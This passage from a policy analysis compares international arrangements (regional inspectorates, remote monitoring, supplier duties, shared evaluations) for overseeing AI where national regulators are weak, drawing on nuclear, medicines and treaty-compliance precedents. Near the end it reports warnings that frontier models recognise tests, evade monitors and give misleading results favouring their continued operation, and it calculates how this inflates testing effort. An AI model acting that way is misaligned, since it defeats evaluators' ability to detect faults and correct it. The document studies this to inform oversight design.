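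The estimate is for a country large enough to need its own unit. In Bangladesh, with more than 170 million people, the unit would cost less than half a US cent per person a year. In Kiribati, which has about 130,000 people, it would cost about US$5 per person and take a dozen of the country's best-trained officials away from schools, clinics and the coastguard. Kiribati would do better to share a unit with its neighbours.

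## Arrangements that ask less of national authorities

In other fields, governments have moved much of the work away from weak national offices. Some have given it to a regional inspectorate, a central monitoring room or the countries that supply the technology, and others accept a foreign regulator's tests. Under each arrangement, the state gives up some control but keeps some duties.

| Arrangement | Working precedent | What the state gives up | What it must still do |
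|---|---|---|---|
| Regional inspectorate | Euratom, ABACC | Control over who inspects its companies | Give inspectors a legal right of entry and enforce it |
| Central remote monitoring | IAEA cameras, seals and sensors | Secrecy about sites on its territory | Allow the equipment in, protect it and admit technicians |
| Duties on supplier states | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Influence over which technology reaches it | Answer suppliers' questions about buyers |
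| Reliance on another body's evaluation | Small medicines regulators | Its own view of most of the evidence | Check that the local product is the one that passed, and test local use |

All four also need an official who answers messages from abroad and somebody in the country who can act in an emergency.

### Regional inspectorates

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has supervised nuclear material in its member countries since 1958. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, explains the procedure in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). A plant's operator keeps records of its nuclear material and reports them, along with the plant's technical features, directly to the Commission. The Commission employs the inspectors and consults a government about each one only before that inspector's first assignment in the country.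 After that, the inspector may enter any relevant site, see the data and question staff at any time. The government can send an official along, but the official may not delay the visit.

If anyone blocks an inspection, the Commission asks the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. The Commission can also punish the operator with anything from a warning to the removal of its nuclear material. Mildenstein lists eight cases since 1990. Seven ended in warnings, and in the other the Commission put a German company under administration.

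European governments accepted this loss of control partly because they wanted American nuclear material. The United States, the largest supplier in the 1950s, insisted that its exports remain traceable and in civilian use. A chip exporter could similarly offer a group of importing countries easier licences in return for a joint inspectorate.

The EU already supervises general-purpose AI models in much this way, since the AI Office deals with developers directly. Few other regions have laws that bind companies without a national statute, or a court that can order entry within days. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) needs much less legal machinery. Argentina and Brazil created it in 1991 to check each other's nuclear activities, and each country's inspectors visit the other's plants.

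According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the agency has a secretariat of twelve, six each from Argentina and Brazil, and eleven support staff. Its inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries, and ABACC calls them in for particular missions. In 2024, 55 of them carried out 112 inspections over 543 inspector-days, about ten days each. At 220 working days a year, that is the work of about two and a half full-time inspectors. ABACC carried out 119 inspections in 2025. The IAEA inspects the same plants, often jointly with ABACC, so outsiders do not have to rely only on the two countries' own findings.

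Proposals for governing AI most often cite the IAEA as their model, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of governance regimes. A regional AI inspectorate appears to have no prominent advocate, although it would suit overseeing local products. Kenya and Tanzania could test the chatbots used in each other's clinics, because both countries work in Kiswahili. If Kiribati shared the 12-person unit costed earlier with Fiji, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Tonga, Tuvalu and Vanuatu, the cost would be spread over about 2.5 million people and fall from about US$5 per person to 26 cents, not counting extra travel and language costs. A regional body could also set its own salaries where civil service rules prevent a ministry from paying analysts enough.

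Both nuclear precedents, however, pool the skills of capable states. Argentina and Brazil could borrow inspectors from their nuclear industries. Ten countries with one qualified AI analyst each could form a useful team, but if none of them had one, they would have to hire foreigners. Borrowing inspectors from industry would also be harder in AI, because an inspector employed by one software firm might learn a competitor's secrets.

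### Central remote monitoring

The IAEA leaves cameras, radiation sensors and seals in nuclear plants to record what happens between inspectors' visits. Some of the equipment sends its data to Vienna or a regional office, where staff and software review it. This saves inspectors from travelling to collect the data and helps the IAEA notice early when a device is failing.

The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, measuring devices, unattended monitors and electronic seals were available more than 99.9 per cent of the time they were needed in the year to June 2025. It calculates availability as one minus the ratio of failures to uses. The figure does not measure how often monitoring would catch a diversion, because a working camera counts as a success even if it points at the wrong door.

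In mid-2025, the IAEA had about 55,600 items of safeguards equipment at its headquarters and in 59 states, including laboratory and computer equipment as well as remote monitors. The equipment cost more than €259 million, an average of about €4,700 per item. The IAEA expects to need more money for replacements from the late 2020s than it has received in the past.

Remote equipment has been especially useful in Ukraine, where it has helped the IAEA track nuclear material at sites inspectors had difficulty reaching. But a government can remove the equipment, as Iran did in June 2022 when it took down 27 of the IAEA's cameras. In February 2026 the IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran. Ansari notes that the IAEA depends on states' consent and cannot enforce its rules alone, and expects any AI equivalent to face the same limit.

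Several writers want something similar for AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the IAEA's combination of inspections, cameras, satellite images and accounting as a model for monitoring computing power. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a plan in stages. National AI safety institutes would test new models and share the results, and governments would agree on common safeguards at AI summits. An international agency would then compare companies' publications with independent findings and try out remote checks protected by cryptography. Finally, its auditors would visit data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring features in the chips.

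This agency would monitor companies and data centres itself. Belfield contrasts it with a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify national jurisdictions, more like ICAO in aviation. For a weak state, certification would show that its national authority is weak and might lead to penalties, while direct monitoring would bypass much of the authority's work.

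Direct monitoring of data centres helps most if training dangerous models requires very large sites. Belfield expected training runs in 2030 to be 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's if trends continued. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models, at under 10²⁶, took less than five times as much. If smaller runs were enough to train dangerous models, more sites in more countries would need monitoring equipment.

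Remote sensors also cannot measure a model's capabilities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that checking them requires inspectors as capable as the developers. A meter could show staff in Geneva that a data centre in Nairobi had doubled its power use, but not that a clinic's chatbot was giving nurses wrong doses.

The host government would still have to authorise the equipment by law, clear it through customs, guarantee power and an internet connection, and let technicians in to repair it. The IAEA has many cameras, but it says its effectiveness depends to a large extent on national and regional accounting systems.

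### Duties on the states that supply chips and models

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member governments, puts most of the work on exporting states. When a company wants to sell equipment on the group's common list, its government asks the buyer's government for assurances about peaceful use and safeguards. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the exporting state can refuse the licence and tell the other members, so that the buyer cannot simply turn to another supplier. The importing state needs an official who can give a reliable answer, but it does not have to trace smugglers on its own.

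*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the group as a precedent but goes much further. A central technical body would monitor the factories that make AI chips. Members could sell or transfer these chips only if the body authorised and tracked the transaction, and requests to supply non-members would normally be refused. The treaty's executive council could also cap the world's yearly production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes possible checks. Companies would document each transfer along the supply chain, while inspectors and cameras in the factories would look for unauthorised production.

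Such a regime needs only a few capable states, but it fails if one of them leaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concedes that shared export controls are hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement. A producer outside the agreement could also sell to anyone. The Khan network ordered its centrifuge parts in Malaysia, which did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a future chip smuggler might also find a factory in a country outside the agreement.

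Duties on supplier states could cover models as well as chips. After the Chernobyl accident, governments agreed on a convention that obliges a state to notify others at once if a nuclear accident might spread radiation to them. Each member must name a contact who is available at any hour. A similar rule for AI would have obliged the United States to warn Australia as soon as it learned of the Medicare breach. The United States would first have needed a law requiring OpenAI to report the breach, but Australia would have needed only a contact to receive the warning.

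These arrangements leave importing countries dependent on suppliers that have their own interests. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that some countries use export controls to gain a strategic advantage, and that this makes others less willing to cooperate on safety. The organisation is based in China, which has a stake in this argument as the main target of the American controls. But Indonesia or Brazil could make the same argument, since the United States now requires licences for chips sent there and neither country had a vote on the rule.

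A bargain might make the dependence more acceptable. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up nuclear weapons and were promised access to civilian nuclear technology in return. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a multilateral body that would negotiate safety standards, use features built into chips to certify compliance, and audit a country if others disputed its record. Checks would take place locally to protect private data. Importers would then help write the rules. However, the checks inside chips do not yet exist in usable form.

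### Relying on another regulator's evaluation

Small medicines regulators rarely assess every new drug from scratch. Under one procedure, the World Health Organization can share its full assessment of a medicine in confidence with a national regulator if the manufacturer agrees. The regulator checks that the product is the same one, considers local matters such as storage in the heat, and aims to decide within 90 days whether to approve it. The regulator remains responsible for the decision.

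AI safety institutes could divide their work in a similar way. Belfield suggests that one institute might specialise in examining models' inner workings and another in testing whether models help people acquire dangerous biological skills. This would also spare companies from repeating the same tests in every country. Qiao and colleagues call for coordinated evaluations whose evidence others can compare and review, and for tools and methods that more countries can use.

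Sharing a full safety evaluation could save authorities many hours. Suppose the evaluation takes 2,000 hours and a local check takes 105, the estimate given earlier for one chatbot in one language. Ten authorities that each did both would spend 21,050 hours. If one did the full evaluation and all ten did a local check, the total would be 3,050 hours, about a seventh as much.

In medicine, though, the smaller regulator can rely on a decision the larger one has made. The EU's AI Office can test a general-purpose model but does not approve it before sale, and Britain's institute tests only what companies submit. A regulator in Accra could read some of their findings, if the developer and the institute allowed it, but would have no approval decision to rely on.

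It is also harder to check that an AI product is the same one that passed. A tablet from an approved factory stays the same, but a supplier can replace a chatbot's model overnight. An official can check an open-weight model by comparing the downloaded file's digital fingerprint with that of the model that passed. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the official has to rely on the developer's statement that it hasn't changed.

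Even an honest and thorough foreign evaluation may miss local conditions, especially the use of languages in which safeguards are weaker. A test in London cannot show how nurses in rural clinics phrase their questions or what they do when the answer is unclear. The 105-hour local check is meant to find such problems, so a regulator that drops it to save money loses the part of the evaluation that nobody else can do.

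Reliance also spreads mistakes. If a reference institute overlooks a fault, every country that relies on it misses the fault too. A second institute would catch some of these faults, but far fewer if it used the same test questions.

### Who controls the outsiders

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* criticises the IAEA's arrangements. Politics in the UN Security Council limits the agency's independence, states without nuclear weapons have little control over how it enforces the rules, and the states that cause most concern can refuse the additional protocol. An AI agency with the same structure would probably have the same faults.

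ABACC addresses such distrust by giving Argentina and Brazil two seats each on its four-member governing commission, so neither government can outvote the other. The countries also alternate the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year. Equal representation is harder to arrange when one member makes the chips and fifty buy them, although rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the Multilateral Fund's committee. Euratom offers a different assurance by applying its rules to civilian nuclear material in France, a nuclear-weapon state, as well as in France's smaller neighbours. Kenya would more easily accept an AI inspectorate that visited data centres in Virginia as readily as those in Nairobi.

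Joint teams can also build trust, but they are expensive. When the IAEA and Euratom first worked together in European plants, the IAEA often sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, just to watch Euratom's inspectors. Mildenstein reports that these joint inspections duplicated routine work and raised costs. In 1992 the two organisations adopted the principle of "one job, one person", with quality controls that let each reach its own conclusion. They also share laboratories, training and equipment. For a weak state, sending a local official with a foreign tester may still be worth the extra cost, because the official learns the work, but one official per visit is enough.

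Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* for overlapping networks instead of a central agency, because networks adapt faster and can survive the failure of any one forum. They also want poorer countries to have a larger part in setting standards. But each network holds its own meetings, and a ministry with three AI officials cannot attend them all. A single agency with shared governance places fewer demands on such a ministry, although it may be less flexible.

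### The office that remains

None of these arrangements works if nobody in the national office responds to warnings, as the IAEA has found in some states with a small quantities protocol. Suppose a monitoring centre abroad learns on a Saturday night that a clinic chatbot has been recommending dangerous doses. A foreign inspector can supply the evidence but cannot visit every clinic, so someone in the country has to take the call, order the supplier to switch the product off, and tell the clinics which patients to check. That official also needs a law that makes the order binding.

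At the salaries assumed earlier, a lawyer, a technical official and a duty officer would cost US$90,000 a year. Allowances for nights and weekends would add US$20,000, and an office and equipment would add US$22,500. The total, US$132,500, is about a fifth of the cost of the full 12-person unit. In Kiribati it would come to roughly a dollar per person a year.

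## Political will, access and measurement as rival constraints

A fully staffed national office can still fail because its government doesn't want to carry out the agreement, because companies hold the evidence the office needs, or because no test measures what the agreement limits. Any of these could be the binding constraint instead of state capacity. Treaty scholars have argued about the first, political will, for more than thirty years.

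### Why states break agreements

Chayes and Chayes (1993) gave the capacity argument its classic form in *On Compliance*. They assume that governments generally tend to keep their treaties, and they give three reasons. Recalculating whether each obligation is worth keeping takes scarce official time, so bureaucracies follow the rule they already have. Governments need not sign treaties that go against their interests. And officials, like other people, feel that they ought to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove the assumption with statistics, because that would mean weighing Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

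When governments that mean to comply with a treaty still fail, Chayes and Chayes blame unclear treaty language, weak capacity and the time that large economic changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met the requirement to report their annual CFC use. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical help. Capacity matters less when a government only has to refrain from doing something, since any state can stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. It matters far more when a government must regulate private companies, as most AI rules would require.

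Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good and that few treaties carry serious penalties, but they doubt that this makes penalties unnecessary. In their analogy, a school board member finds that orchestras that rehearse less play no more wrong notes at concerts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But those orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they mostly write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues call the difference between what a treaty requires and what governments would have done without it the depth of cooperation.

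Their model of two countries that cut tariffs shows why deeper treaties need stronger penalties. Each country gains by cheating while the other complies, and the other then retaliates. In outline, cheating does not pay if

G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

where G is the one-off gain from cheating, L is the loss in each period of retaliation, n is the number of such periods, and δ is the present value of one unit of benefit a period later. With δ at 0.95, two periods of retaliation deter cheating only if the gain is below 1.85 times L, while permanent retaliation deters gains of up to 19 times L. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, both countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

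The result depends heavily on how patient governments are. Suppose a government thinks a short lead in AI could be decisive, and so values each year's benefits at half the previous year's. Even permanent retaliation would then deter it only if it gained less from cheating than it would lose from one year of retaliation, because all its future losses, discounted this way, add up to one year's loss (0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1).

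Downs and colleagues also point to capable states that cheated. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and Japan built a cruiser 20 per cent heavier than it had announced. Both navies had people who could weigh a ship. Rich countries were also often the main offenders under fishing agreements, though they could have afforded to monitor their own catches.

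The two sides make different predictions:

| Evidence | If capacity binds | If will binds |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of aid | Compliance rises | Little changes |
| Effect of penalties, with the same staff | Little changes | Compliance rises |
| Who breaks the rules | Mostly weak states | Strong states too, where a rule costs them most |
| Effect of stricter rules | Failures rise with the workload | Failures rise with the gain from cheating |

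Some of the record suggests that capacity is the constraint. Most national ozone units do their job now that the Multilateral Fund pays for them. But Downs and colleagues note that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, so the aid supported a treaty that was fairly shallow. Thailand quickly reformed its aviation authority after other countries restricted its airlines, which suggests that the constraint there was political will.

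Aid is an imperfect test of whether weak capacity limits compliance. A government that always had the staff may still comply better after a grant because it wants the next one. Lending a trained inspector is a better test than sending cash, since a government that does not want the inspections gains little from borrowing an inspector.

### How the choice of treaties blurs the test

Governments decide which treaties to join, so members differ from non-members before the treaty has any effect. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) studies an article of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty under which countries promise not to restrict certain currency payments. Countries that accepted the article were already likely to comply, partly for reasons that no dataset records. Estimates that ignore this considerably overstate the article's effect.

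Suppose 60 of 100 countries join a treaty and 54 of them keep its rule, while 12 of the 40 outsiders behave the same way. Compliance is 90 per cent among members and 30 per cent among outsiders, but if 50 of the members would have kept the rule anyway, the treaty changed the behaviour of only four countries. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, dispute von Stein's conclusions and argue that a treaty can both screen for countries likely to comply anyway and constrain its members. The treaty in this example does both, though screening accounts for most of the gap in compliance.

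Selection can also make capacity look more important than it is, because unwilling governments tend to stay out and so never appear as violators. In the same example, suppose five of the six members that broke the rule lacked staff and one chose to break it. A researcher who studied only members would blame weak capacity for five of the six failures. But if 24 of the 28 outsiders that did not follow the rule had rejected it, unwillingness explains 25 of all 34 failures. AI has no binding worldwide treaty yet, so almost all the unwillingness is still missing from compliance records.

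Aid programmes have the same problem because states volunteer for them. A fund with more good applications than money could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners and losers a few years later. The Pandemic Fund, which cannot meet most of the requests it receives, could try this. The comparison would show how much capacity matters among governments that want help, but not among those that never apply.

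### Iran

Iran has the technical means to account for its nuclear material. It has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and it is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Before June 2025, inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 440.9 kg it had enriched to that level. Yet the IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026.

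The IAEA stopped work in Iran because of the fighting after the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February, eight months after their first strikes on its nuclear sites. Iran did not order the stoppage. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June and again in September. But Iran had sent no information about its other facilities in the months before June, and inspectors could not visit them, although the 2025 attacks had left ten of them untouched.

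Iran says it is restricting inspections because it is under attack. In a February 2026 letter, it told the IAEA that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it refused to discuss inspections while the American president threatened its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. It said it would resume its duties in full once conditions allowed. Iran's envoy argued that holding the country responsible blames the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

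Fear of attack is a real reason to keep inspectors out, because an accurate list of what survived in a bombed tunnel would help whoever wanted to bomb it again. It is also a different reason from a shortage of staff. But it does not explain all of Iran's conduct. Iran stopped giving the IAEA early designs of new plants and stopped applying the additional protocol in February 2021, more than four years before the first strikes. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, the day before the strikes began. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports a joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors out. The United States bombed some of these sites, so the statement is not neutral, but the IAEA also reports that its inspectors could return at short notice.

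More nuclear accountants would not change Iran's position. Because of its refusal, the IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, or whether the plant holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Chayes and Chayes think a regime needs only an acceptable overall level of compliance. Safeguards can tolerate dozens of late forms from countries with a little uranium in a hospital, but cannot easily tolerate one refusal from a country whose stock could supply up to ten bombs, by the IAEA Director General's estimate.

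An AI regime could meet the same refusal. A register of the largest data centres, with their locations and power supplies, would help inspectors, but it would also help an enemy plan a strike or a cyberattack.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier AI, spent the summer of 2026 building separate groups. Tanner and colleagues describe Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Its June summit in Washington added ten partners, for a total of 24, and produced a joint statement on AI that 34 other countries signed with the United States. Three weeks later in Shanghai, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement for China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. At the UN's Geneva Dialogue between the two events, a White House adviser spoke for the United States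 about adoption and economic growth. Experts at a July meeting feared that the two groups together would deepen the split, and doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models.

In the consultations before Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. This seems to support the capacity argument, but much of what is called capacity-building is help with using AI, so many governments may have been asking for data centres and training courses rather than regulators.

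The US government's record on AI testing shows that it can act when it wants to. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to the most advanced models before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Yet in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

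Some secrecy is reasonable, since test results may describe new ways to hack. The US government could still publish who runs the tests and what happens to a model that fails. Without that information, a regulator in Accra or London cannot rely on American testing, no matter how large its staff is.

An easily met duty would help to distinguish a lack of will from a lack of capacity. Suppose a treaty required the US and Chinese governments only to name an office that answers AI emergency calls at any hour. Either government could staff it within a week, so a refusal would show that will is the constraint. If both named an office but calls went unanswered because nobody on duty understood them, a lack of qualified staff would be the better explanation.

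### Evidence that stays inside the company

In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave evaluators at METR access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

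METR's staff saw the evidence, but readers of the published report cannot check the estimate against it. A ministry with a hundred analysts could verify it no better than a ministry with one. Anthropic has a serious reason for withholding the evidence, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make competition more dangerous. Nuclear inspectors handle a similar problem by examining plants in confidence and publishing only their conclusions. But they work under a treaty, while METR had access because Anthropic agreed to it, and the company could decline next time.

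The experts at the July meeting also complained that outsiders see little of how developers manage risk internally, beyond their safety frameworks and the model cards they publish with each release. They suggested deciding separately what the public should see and what should go only to regulators and evaluators.

The EU's AI Office, which can now demand documents, could test whether lack of access or lack of staff limits it more. It could give ten analysts a developer's public risk report and one analyst the full file, then ask both to estimate how fast the developer's models are improving. If later models showed that the single analyst's estimate was much more accurate, access would matter more than the number of analysts. If full files went unread for months, the Office would need more people.

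### Tests that stop measuring

Even officials with full access need a test that measures what the rule limits. The United Nations panel's preliminary report calls evaluation methods underdeveloped and the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic". It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, which supports the capacity argument. But even the best-staffed institute would still have some of this difficulty with measurement.

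One problem is that tests become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score had been about 5 per cent when the tier appeared in July 2025. Near the top of the scale, a test hardly separates a strong model from a much stronger one. A model that solves 97 per cent of such problems would get a perfect score on 50 of them about 22 per cent of the time (0.97⁵⁰), so a perfect score would not show whether its true rate was 97 or 99.9 per cent.

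The test setup also affects the score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to results from ARC Prize, the test's maker, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If a treaty imposed extra duties on models scoring above 80 per cent, the choice of setup would decide whether they applied to Astra.

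A more troubling problem is that, as the United Nations panel warns, leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) notes that OpenAI documented more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra, and better evasion of monitors in some tests.

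Extra staff can compensate when a model recognises only some of the tests it is given. Testers who ask 300 questions have a 95 per cent chance of catching the clinic chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in a hundred answers. If the underlying model recognised nine tests in ten and behaved perfectly in those, testers would see a failure only once in a thousand answers and would need about 3,000 questions for the same chance. The work would grow from 105 hours to 1,050, or roughly half a year for one person. If the model recognised every test, no number of testers would find the fault.

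A regime with a poor measure can fail even when everyone complies. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the international whaling convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high.

Shipping offers a way around the measurement problem. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could see them, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. New rules in 1978 required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could see the tanks in port and detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty, but it could work only because inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks.

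A comparable AI rule would require developers to keep complete logs of what their agents do and to search them on a fixed schedule. Inspectors could check a sample of the logs without designing a test that the model would not recognise. To learn whether measurement is still the limit, several well-staffed institutes with full access could assess the same model separately and compare their findings with a year of such logs. Hiring more testers would be the remedy if the institutes' findings agreed with the logs but they could not keep up with new models, and would not be if the institutes disagreed widely with one another or all missed failures that the logs recorded.
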